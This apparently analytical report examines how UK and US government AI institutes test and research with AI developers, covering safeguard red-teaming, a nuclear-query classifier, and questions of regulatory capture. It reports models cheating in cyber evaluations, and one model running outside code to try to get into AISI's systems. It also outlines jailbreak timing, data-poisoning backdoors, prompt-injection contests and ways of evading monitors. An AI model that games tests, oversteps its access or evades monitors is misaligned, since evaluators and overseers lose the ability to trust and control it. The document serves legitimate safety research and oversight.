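In one American case, the government helped build a safeguard as well as doing the testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. It then worked with Anthropic and the department's national laboratories on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

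Anthropic says the main difficulty was that the NNSA couldn't reveal classified information and Anthropic couldn't hand over its users' conversations. The agency therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic was allowed to see, and Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. To test it, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some harmful and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and the two repeated the cycle.

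In preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the nuclear weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Since its only errors were missed harmful prompts, nearly three-quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful. The small share of benign prompts weakens the evidence that the classifier rarely flags harmless conversations. If there were 300 prompts, for instance, only about 80 were benign, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a 9 per cent chance of making no mistake on those 80. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so even a small rate of false alarms could produce more false alarms than true ones.

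Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards, and it raised false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic published no detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

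The NNSA supplied the warning signs and then checked the classifier built from them. Auditors call this a self-review threat, because the assessor is judging work it helped to produce. Few people outside the government know enough about nuclear weapons to recognise a dangerous question, so it is hard to see who else could have checked the classifier. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

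## Whether the testing makes products safer

Government testers have found flaws that companies then corrected, such as the two in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within a business day. It is less clear whether the products as a whole became harder to misuse, and how much of any improvement came from the institutes. The best public evidence covers only a few systems and doesn't separate the institutes' work from the companies' own.

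### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. AISI judged safeguards mainly by how long an expert attacker needed to find a universal jailbreak. It compared the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The expert needed ten minutes on the older system because a publicly known technique worked. The newer one required a new attack that took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

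Measuring the effort needed to get past safeguards is sensible because testers search for weaknesses each time, so a developer can't do well merely by blocking last year's attacks. AISI also expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

But this comparison covers only two systems, which AISI didn't name and which may come from different companies. Elsewhere in the same report, AISI found that two recent models from different providers took very different amounts of time to break, again on biological misuse. So some of the 40-fold difference could be between a company that invests heavily in safeguards and one that doesn't. The UK government nevertheless told the press that the time had risen "between model generations" and called this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

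AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The better safeguards made misuse harder but didn't prevent it.

The gains were also uneven. In a talk that FAR.AI published as *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team described a model that took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological requests, but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. AISI also found systems that answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, and it saw little progress in models with public weights.

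AISI said it would publish the report regularly, but it appears not to have published a second edition by early December 2026, so the figures for 2026 are scattered. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that took six hours to develop. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with many steps. The year before, AISI had found most subjects other than biology much easier to break, so six hours may mean that OpenAI's cyber safeguards had improved a lot.

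Comparing hours across years can be misleading, though, because the testers' methods change too. AISI had its own automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks by the time it tested GPT-5.5. If its testers had become faster, the hours understate how much the safeguards improved.

### Counts of vulnerabilities

Another way to judge the work would be to count the flaws that the institutes found and the companies fixed. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, then a minister at DSIT, told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release, but he gave no figure.

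DSIT (2026) gave none either when it reported on its performance for the year to March 2026. It said AISI had tested more than 30 models, and it listed the Trends Report as a key achievement. The department reports AISI's work under the aim of "technology you can trust". Its only indicator for that aim is the share of adults who say they have come across potentially harmful content online, which could change for many reasons unrelated to AISI.

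The available figures are hard to use. In its review of 2025, AISI reported dozens of vulnerabilities from its work with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 from a contest with Gray Swan in which people attacked AI agents. Raconteur gives what seems to be the same figure as more than 62,000 harmful behaviours from 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymised models. If so, the 62,000 are successful attacks, about 3.4 per cent of all attempts, and thousands of them may exploit the same weakness.

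A count of separate flaws would be better, but a rising count could mean that products got worse, or that testers worked harder or had better access. To interpret it, the public would need to know how serious each flaw was, whether the company fixed it, and whether the fix withstood further attacks.

### Who deserves the credit

AISI credits most of the progress to the companies' work. The Trends Report mentions training methods such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and monitors such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. It also mentions greater effort to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly, the area where government testers contributed most directly.

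AISI has some evidence that safeguards didn't improve simply because models became more capable. Using attacks from the contest with Gray Swan, it compared models' resistance with their scores on a difficult science exam. Differences in exam score accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. AISI also thinks that a more capable model can be easier to attack, for example if the attacker writes in a code that the model understands but its weaker monitor doesn't. This suggests that improving the safeguards took deliberate work.

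The companies did much of the testing themselves. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the company used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 chip-hours, or about 80 years of computing on one chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also used expert attackers, outside testers and bug bounties.

If OpenAI's own search would have found nine out of ten of AISI's attacks a few weeks later, AISI's contribution would be the tenth attack, plus a few weeks of protection against the other nine. Estimating the real share that OpenAI would have found would require knowing which flaws each group found, and when, while testing the same version. OpenAI's results for GPT-5 come closest to this, but AISI had much better access than the other groups.

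A count of the flaws that testers find could also understate the institutes' effect. A company that expects a government team to attack its product may work harder on it beforehand, leaving fewer flaws to find.

Both sides also have reasons to describe the work as a success. The companies benefit from saying that a government has tested their products, and AISI has to justify its budget to ministers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that AISI's findings strengthen "safeguards in real systems" but gives no data to support this. The most believable claims are specific and a little embarrassing to the organization making them. For example, OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent its account of releasing GPT-5 before it had finished patching a known jailbreak.

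### Old attacks and new ones

Even an honest company can overestimate how well a fix works if it tests the fix only against attacks it already knows. In a hypothetical example, a government team gives a company 50 attacks, and the company's classifier blocks 5 of them. After the company trains the classifier on those attacks, the classifier blocks 48 of them. Another team then writes 50 attacks that the company has never seen, and the classifier blocks 20.

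| Test (invented figures) | Attacks blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported attacks, before the fix | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| The same attacks, after the fix | 48 of 50 | 96% |
| Attacks the company has never seen, after the fix | 20 of 50 | 40% |

All three figures are correct. The 96 per cent figure shows that the company has dealt with the attacks it was told about, which is useful if those attacks are circulating online. The 40 per cent figure is the better guide to how the classifier will do against new attacks, but it is based on only 50 attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 54 per cent.

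The example doesn't include the old classifier's result on the new attacks. If the old classifier also blocked 20 of them, the fix only taught the classifier to recognise 50 particular attacks. If it blocked 5, the fix also made the classifier better at blocking new ones.

A block rate can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one success. If the classifier blocks each new attack 40 per cent of the time, independently, it has about a 1 per cent chance of stopping five different attacks in a row. That is a good reason to measure how long an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, as AISI did, and to treat block rates as supporting evidence.

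In November 2026, AISI published a case study of monitor testing showing that the way evaluators select attacks can undermine a claim that a monitor is reliable.

### AISI's own standards

In February 2025 AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, which set out five steps for developers. The developer first states what its safeguards have to achieve. It then describes the safeguards it plans to use, collects evidence on whether they are good enough, and plans how to keep checking them after release. Finally, it justifies its conclusion that the evidence and plan are sufficient.

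A company needs to set its target before it sees the test results, because afterward it can always choose one that it has met. In the invented example, a company that had promised only to block known attacks could report success at 96 per cent, while one that had promised to stop a skilled and patient attacker would have to report failure.

The example safety case AISI published that May shows how a developer might use safeguard tests to estimate the risk itself. A hypothetical developer takes its red-teamers' estimates of the effort needed to get past the safeguards and enters them into a model of how many people would try to cause harm and how many the extra effort would deter. It keeps updating the risk estimate after launch, so that a new jailbreak raises the estimate and the developer has to respond.

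A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break would hardly deter someone planning a weapon over several months. But an amateur may never find the attack, and an expert's jailbreak may stop working after the company patches it. If the expert posts it online, others can use it within minutes until the company notices. The speed of the company's response may therefore matter as much as the seven hours it took to find the jailbreak.

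Both documents help people decide whether a safeguard is good enough. Neither was designed to measure how much a government tester improved it.

### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test of a fix would use attacks that the company hasn't seen. An institute could arrange this with little extra work by reporting a random half of its attacks and withholding the rest until the company says the fix is ready. Vulnerabilities the institute knows about would stay open in the meantime, so it should do this before release or, for a product already in use, limit the delay to a few days.

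The people who test a fix should not have helped with it. Testers who advised the company may look hardest where they already found weaknesses, and the company may have tuned its safeguards to their style of attack. In principle, AISI and CAISI could each check repairs the other had advised on. But in 2025 both worked on the same Anthropic classifiers, so a group involved in neither engagement would be better.

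The last requirement, a comparison with companies that don't take part, is the hardest to meet. FAR.AI came close to a fair comparison in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models by how much it costs an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It tested four models under the same conditions in July 2026. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

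The two companies that did best in FAR.AI's ranking have also worked most publicly with both institutes on safeguards, which fits the view that the collaboration helps. But companies that care about safeguards are also more likely to invite testers, so they might have done just as well without them. Google doesn't show how a company does without collaboration, since AISI has tested Gemini and has an agreement with Google DeepMind. FAR.AI has tested safeguards for OpenAI, but its ranking is still more independent than anything the institutes or the companies have published.

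In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 without AISI's usual pre-release testing, which created a rough natural experiment. An independent team could compare that version's safeguards with those of earlier versions that AISI had tested. A single comparison wouldn't settle much, because Anthropic changed other things between versions, but comparisons across several releases and companies would start to be informative.

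### Safer products and a safer public

An attacker who fails with one model can try another, so making a product safer doesn't make the public safer by the same amount. AISI accepts that developers can't protect every system that reaches a given level of ability, partly because such systems become cheaper to build over time. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models still allow time to prepare before criminals can get the same abilities cheaply. The Trends Report put publicly available models four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

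Whether testing makes products safer also depends on which harms it covers. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's analysis of models before release had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister replied that a number of the images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law, according to Westminster Brief. The criticism is a little unfair to AISI, whose safeguard work has concentrated on weapons and hacking, but it applies better to ministers who cite that work as evidence that AI products in general are becoming safer.

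## Papers written jointly by institutes and companies

When an institute tests a company's safeguards by attacking them, the public learns little about what it found. Joint research is more open because the two sides publish their results and anyone can check the reasoning. But outsiders still learn little about how an institute and a company choose a research question or what terms they agree to.

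University researchers who wanted to work with AISI could apply through a public form, with a CV, a 500-word proposal and a list of publications. AISI offered some of them funding or computing time. Projects with companies have no comparable public procedure and probably start with conversations between people who already know each other from testing.

A paper lists its authors and occasionally their contributions. In the papers discussed here and the accompanying announcements, neither the institutes nor the companies have explained whether a company could have delayed or vetoed publication. A company hardly needs a formal veto, since it can decline to supply a model or keep its employees from signing the paper. Companies also commonly review their employees' papers before release.

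### The data-poisoning study

Data poisoning is possible because language models learn from public web text, which almost anyone can write. An attacker can use data poisoning to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the testers don't know the phrase.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues asked how many documents an attacker would need to poison a language model. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, attacks get harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. The largest model in the study was trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), so an attacker who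 needed 0.1 per cent of that would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the length the team used.

The team trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). The training text had about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to see whether more clean text would reduce the effect of the poisoned documents. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

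Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's text. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text.

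One hundred poisoned documents were too few to backdoor a model of any size, but 250 worked at every size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was about as easy to poison as the smallest, although it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues also continued training Pythia, an open model from the non-profit EleutherAI, with documents that taught it to switch from English to German at the trigger. They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a trigger would make them answer harmful requests they normally refuse. In all these tests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the team raised the clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000.

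The study has substantial limits. Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. The most capable commercial models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor would survive a realistic version of the safety training that developers give a model after training it on web text. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues nevertheless write that attacks become easier as models grow, a reasonable forecast that goes beyond the model sizes they trained. Anthropic was more careful in its own account, saying it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

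The paper lists its 13 authors and what each of them did, which is the best public account of how the work on such a project is divided.

| Organisation | Authors | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | 6 | Early experiments behind the main hypothesis, jointly with AISI; further experiments for the appendices |
| AISI | 4 | Early experiments; most of the Pythia, Llama and GPT-3.5 work; leadership of the project and the writing |
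| Anthropic | 3 | The 72 models trained from scratch |

The hypothesis seems to have come from the public side, because Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of AISI ran the experiments that led to it, though it isn't clear whether Anthropic was already involved by then. Anthropic's staff then ran the most expensive test of it, probably on the company's own computers. The Pythia work ran on Baskerville, a publicly funded supercomputer in Birmingham, and the team also used Isambard-AI in Bristol, which DSIT funds.

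This arrangement gave the public researchers an experiment they would have struggled to run themselves. It also means the main result rests on work done mostly inside the company. The Pythia experiments are a useful partial check, because AISI ran them on machines that Anthropic didn't control and found the same pattern.

The partners published the findings but withheld code and data that might help an attacker. They argued that publishing helps defenders more than attackers, since an attacker has to plant the documents first and a developer can then inspect the data and the trained model. AISI published only a short summary, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, and referred readers to Anthropic's website or the paper for details.

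### Two papers with several companies

The most widely signed joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), makes an argument and reports no new experiments. It points out that models solving hard problems have to write out some of their reasoning, because the written text is their working memory. A monitor can read that text and sometimes catch an intention to misbehave. The paper warns that this could stop working, for instance if developers trained models to produce reasoning that looks good.

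"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results in system cards, and consider those results when training and releasing models. Of its 41 authors, 6 worked at AISI and 22, more than half, worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the companies that would have to act on the advice. The authors signed as individuals and did not commit their employers.

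The advice is mild. Developers should "consider" readability alongside other evidence and may decide that losing some of it is justified. AISI's staff might have asked for more if they had written alone. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper, and advice from people in such positions has a better chance of changing practice. The Frontier Model Forum, in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), recommended developing standards for measuring readability and using it in development and release decisions.

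*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) comes much closer to evaluating products. It reports on a public contest in which people tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in emails, web pages or code. Gray Swan, which had earlier run a larger contest with AISI, ran this one. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it.

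The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeding, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5 per cent. The 31 authors include three Anthropic employees and staff from OpenAI, Meta, AISI and CAISI, but nobody from Google. AISI and some of the companies sponsored the contest. Anthropic, whose model did best, helped to design the scenarios, as did OpenAI, Amazon and Meta.

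There are still reasons to trust the ranking. Participants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't favour a particular model, and in nearly every scenario a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. Meta had 11 authors, the most of any organisation, yet its model belonged to a group of open models that were generally less robust. The exact percentages are less reliable as measures of real danger, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for.

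Each company received the data on attacks against its own models and the open ones, while AISI and CAISI received all of it. The institutes can therefore study how well one attack works against rival companies' models, which no company can do with the data it received. The partners publicly released the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on an open Chinese model but on none of the closed ones.

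Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Google DeepMind is now among the listed partners.

### How common joint papers are

AISI's website does not give the share of its papers that have company co-authors. It lists the papers by Souly and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues among AISI's own research, but names the authors without their employers. Calculating the share would require checking each paper.

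Rough evidence suggests that papers with the big developers are a minority. In *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025), AISI described ten papers it was presenting at a leading machine-learning conference. The only partners it named were EleutherAI and Gray Swan, neither of them a big developer, though some papers may have had company co-authors it didn't mention. Of the nearly 100 posts on AISI's blog up to late October 2026, the data-poisoning post is the only one whose title or summary presents a research result as joint work with a big developer. This count misses some joint work, since neither the reasoning paper nor the 2026 contest has its own post there.

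Counting jointly written papers would also miss another kind of influence, because a paper written entirely by AISI staff may depend on a helpful-only model that a company lent.

### The agreement with Google DeepMind

In December 2025, AISI and Google DeepMind formalised their joint research in a memorandum of understanding, as part of a wider partnership between the company and DSIT. AISI announced the memorandum in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, promising shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and dedicated work between the two teams. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, also promised access to its proprietary models.

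Both announcements covered research on AI's effects on the economy and on monitoring models' reasoning, which would build on the 2025 paper. For the economic work, the partners plan to simulate real-world tasks, have experts score them, and sort them by features such as complexity to help predict effects on jobs. Isaac and Larter also listed "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows instructions correctly but behaves in ways that are bad for the user. AISI did not include this area in its announcement, but it described its list as initial.

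AISI and Google DeepMind didn't explain how they would choose projects within these areas or handle disagreements about publishing results. By late October 2026, AISI's blog had no announcements of joint findings under the agreement, but ten months is a short time for research.

AISI also tests Google DeepMind's models. In *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2025), asked the company whether the partnership might affect AISI's objectivity. William Isaac, the company's director of responsibility, didn't answer directly, but said that the agreement created "a separate kind of relationship", that it concerned future questions more than current models, and that the researchers would publish their work for anyone to review. Neither side would pay the other, and both would contribute people and research resources.

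The claim that the research relationship is separate from testing is hard to reconcile with the announcements. AISI wrote that the new agreement builds on the existing testing work, and Isaac himself wrote with Larter that it broadens the partnership "from testing". Research and testing might still be separate in practice if different AISI staff did them and didn't report to each other, but neither side has promised that. They clearly overlap in the work with Anthropic, since Davies leads AISI's attack team and is a core contributor to the poisoning paper.

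Some of the questions already apply today. Google can monitor the reasoning of its current models, and people talk to Gemini about their feelings. Isaac's promise to publish is worth more if it covers results that Google DeepMind dislikes.

### What medicine found about sponsored research

Medicine has the best evidence on whether company involvement changes research, because companies pay for many trials of their own drugs and others test the same drugs independently. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review from the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies with independent ones. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

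Cochrane reported its findings as risk ratios. If 60 of every 100 independent studies favour a drug, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that about 76 of every 100 company-sponsored studies do.

| Compared with other studies, how often did company-sponsored studies have... | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness that favoured the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions that favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
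| Conclusions that agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The last row suggests that conclusions in companies' studies were more likely to be more favorable than the results supported. Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of method and somewhat better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

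The bias must then come from choices that those checks don't cover. The researchers suggested several possibilities, including the framing of questions, selective reporting and spin, according to Medical Xpress (2017). For example, a company might run a flawless trial but choose a question that suits it, such as how its drug compares with a placebo, when doctors want to know how it compares with a rival drug.

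Some of the difference may not come from bias, since companies may mostly pay for large trials of drugs they already expect to work. Comparing trials of similar treatments partly corrects for this. A team that presented early figures from such a comparison at the Peer Review Congress found a ratio of 0.90, which by the usual convention means that commercially funded trials showed effects about a tenth larger. That gap is smaller than Cochrane's figures might suggest.

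Isaac's assurance about money addresses only part of medical researchers' concern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 company-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 91.5 per cent of those with at least one company employee among the authors and 78.8 per cent of the rest. Authorship may not be the cause, since companies may put their own staff on the trials they expect to go well. But the comparison is a reason not to assume that unpaid co-authorship is harmless, particularly when the company also supplies models and data that the institute can't get elsewhere.

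### How far the medical evidence carries over

Anthropic had no obvious reason to want the poisoning study to find that 250 documents were enough to poison a model, since any developer that trains on web text has the same weakness. As a potential victim, it had good reason to want the true number. Unlike a drug trial, the study did not test a sponsor's product whose sales would rise with a good result.

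Animal research offers a closer comparison. In *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, the independent studies found larger benefits. Perhaps companies want accurate animal results when deciding whether to pay for human trials. But 18 of 19 sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones, a difference that could be due to chance. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, there is little evidence on basic research, and what exists is not reassuring.

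If the poisoning paper is biased, it is biased towards alarm. A worrying result helps an institute justify its budget and supports Anthropic's image as a company that takes AI's dangers seriously. The sentence about attacks getting easier as models grow is the kind of small overstatement one would expect from those incentives, although the paper lists the limits a few paragraphs later.

The medical evidence applies more directly to the prompt-injection contest, which ranks products, and to research on chatbots and wellbeing. If AISI and Google DeepMind study whether confiding in a chatbot makes people lonelier or more dependent, they are studying possible harm from a product that Google sells. A reassuring result from that project would call for much the same caution as a drug company's trial, and for independent replication.

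### Questions a joint agenda may leave out

Kahn reported that the Google DeepMind partnership will study foundational questions and won't recommend specific policies, though its findings may influence how governments regulate AI. For example, it might show how quickly AI could take over office tasks without taking a position on whether companies should help pay to retrain the people affected.

Other omissions are harder to spot because nobody announces them. The most important open question in the poisoning study was whether a backdoor survives the safety training that commercial models go through. Anthropic does that training and could have tried it on one of the poisoned models, which would have shown the public more about real products than any other experiment. It may have had an ordinary reason not to, such as cost or secrecy about its methods, and the paper leaves the question to future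 work.

The economic research could have a similar gap. Simulated tasks can indicate which jobs AI might do, but Google's records would show what its business customers use Gemini for and how that changes. AISI and Google DeepMind haven't said whether the shared data includes such records.

AISI studies some awkward questions on its own. Its 2026 blog includes findings that models cheat in all of its cyber evaluations and that the wording of a question affects how much a model flatters the user. It needed no company's agreement to publish them. But some questions can only be answered with a company's internal data, and AISI can't study those unless the company cooperates. It could show which questions go unstudied for this reason by publishing, once a year, the research questions it proposed to each developer and which ones the developer declined.

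## What institutes learn, and what closeness does to their judgement

Working with developers has given the British government skills and tools it lacked in 2023. Some of these gains are easy to verify because the results are public, but the main evidence for others is the word of people who support the work.

### What government has gained

The easiest gain to verify is Inspect, a software framework for testing language models, which AISI made freely available in April 2024. A tester writes a task, and Inspect gives it to a model, lets the model use tools such as a command line, and scores the result, sometimes by having a second model grade the answers. AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests and software for isolating an AI agent while it works. In June 2026 it released an Engineering Playbook with parts of the system it uses to run its own tests.

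Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Developers have built on it too. Anthropic's Petri, a tool released in 2025 to probe models in simulated situations, runs on Inspect, and AISI has since used Petri to test an OpenAI model.

It is harder to verify what AISI's staff have learned. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with drawing technical talent into government despite lower salaries, but that doesn't show what the recruits know now or how long they stay. The institute's published work is better evidence. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an automated monitor that AISI staff built to read the full record of each cyber test and mark any point where the model broke the rules. They revised the monitor several times to reduce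 false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by running it on cases of cheating they had found by hand. Governments need to be able to detect cheating because a model that cheats on a test can look more capable than it is.

AISI's methods have also reached other governments. In July 2026 an international network of ten members, including AISI and CAISI, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which is meant to complement American guidance from NIST. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's topics as choosing suitable tests, keeping results comparable, getting a model's best performance, and keeping proper logs. It is unclear how much AISI contributed to the guidance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help. The network includes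 only eight countries besides Britain, plus the European Union, so either some of these organisations are outside it or the figure includes planned ones.

The clearest case of AISI's knowledge reaching policy came on 30 November 2026, when Andy Burnham, the prime minister, read from a letter by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, to a committee of senior MPs. They had warned him that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it. Burnham then proposed four principles for international talks, including that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript. Burnham told the MPs that conversations with leading people at the AI companies, including Anthropic, had also prompted his intervention.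 AISI probably learned much of what it knows about the companies' internal use of AI from the same firms, so his two sources were not fully independent.

Some of these gains did not require closeness to developers. AISI could have written Inspect, helped with the international guidance and tested models with public weights without any company's cooperation. But it needed the companies' cooperation to learn how their safeguards and internal monitors work, to test models with the safeguards off, and to see models before release. The case for closeness rests on this narrower set of gains, which the public is least able to check.

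### What capture means

A public body is captured when the influence of the firms it oversees causes a lasting shift in its decisions, away from the public interest and towards the firms' interests. An institute that agrees with Anthropic because Anthropic is right is not captured, and neither is one that publishes less because ministers told it to. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), use a stricter definition that requires the industry to cause the shift on purpose. By their standard, an institute that softened its reports without being asked would not be captured, though the public would be no better off than if a firm had asked.

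The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry wants things that only the state can provide, such as subsidies, fixed prices, and barriers to new competitors. Politicians want votes and money. The industry therefore "acquires" regulation that works mainly for its benefit, as when an established trade backs a licensing law that keeps newcomers out.

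AISI has little of this kind to offer, since it has no regulatory powers. Stigler's account could apply later if Britain made AISI's technical advice into compulsory standards that only the largest developers could afford to meet. It already fits the American government better, because the White House decided in the summer of 2026 which companies could use certain new models.

Capture can also come from depending on a firm for information. The firm chooses which models, logs and staff the public body sees, and those choices shape the body's conclusions even if nobody lies. A body with no regulatory powers is more vulnerable to this than a regulator that can demand documents. In its cheating study, AISI wanted to know whether models reasoned about cheating before they did it. It had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of that analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. AISI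 disclosed the gap, but it still could not answer the question for two of the three OpenAI models.

James Kwak, a legal scholar, described a less visible kind of capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He sought to explain why American regulators had so often shared the banks' view of finance before the crash of 2008, although few had taken bribes. He suggested that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, admire for their status, or know socially. Regulators captured in this way sincerely believe they are serving the public.

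AISI has no power to regulate, but cultural capture is still a real possibility there. Its researchers have much the same training as the developers' safety staff, write papers with them, and in some cases used to work beside them. In its report on a testing accident in July 2026, AISI called itself a "trusted testing partner" when explaining why it could switch off the developers' filters.

If an institute worried only about the dangers that interest its partners, that would be one sign of cultural capture. AISI's record is mixed. Its safeguard testing concentrates on weapons and hacking, as the companies' own testing does, but it also studies how people come to rely on chatbots, and companies that sell chatbots have little to gain from its findings. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that, in a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI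 for emotional purposes in the past year and 4 per cent did so daily. AISI also found that people in an online community for a companion app described something like withdrawal when the service went down.

### Unwelcome findings

The best evidence against capture is that AISI publishes results that are unwelcome to its partners. In its cheating study, every model broke the rules in some of the cyber tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates.

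| Model | Developer | Share of 475 test runs in which the model tried to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

With 475 runs each, a rate could be off by about three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. AISI treated the rates as minimums because its monitor may have missed some attempts. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

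This finding could embarrass individual companies even though every model cheated, because AISI named the models and concluded that the differences between them depended largely on how each company trains its models, which puts the responsibility on the companies. But AISI didn't name the model in its most striking example. That model faced a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, and it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI may have wanted to spare a partner or may have thought the name unimportant, and outsiders can't tell which.

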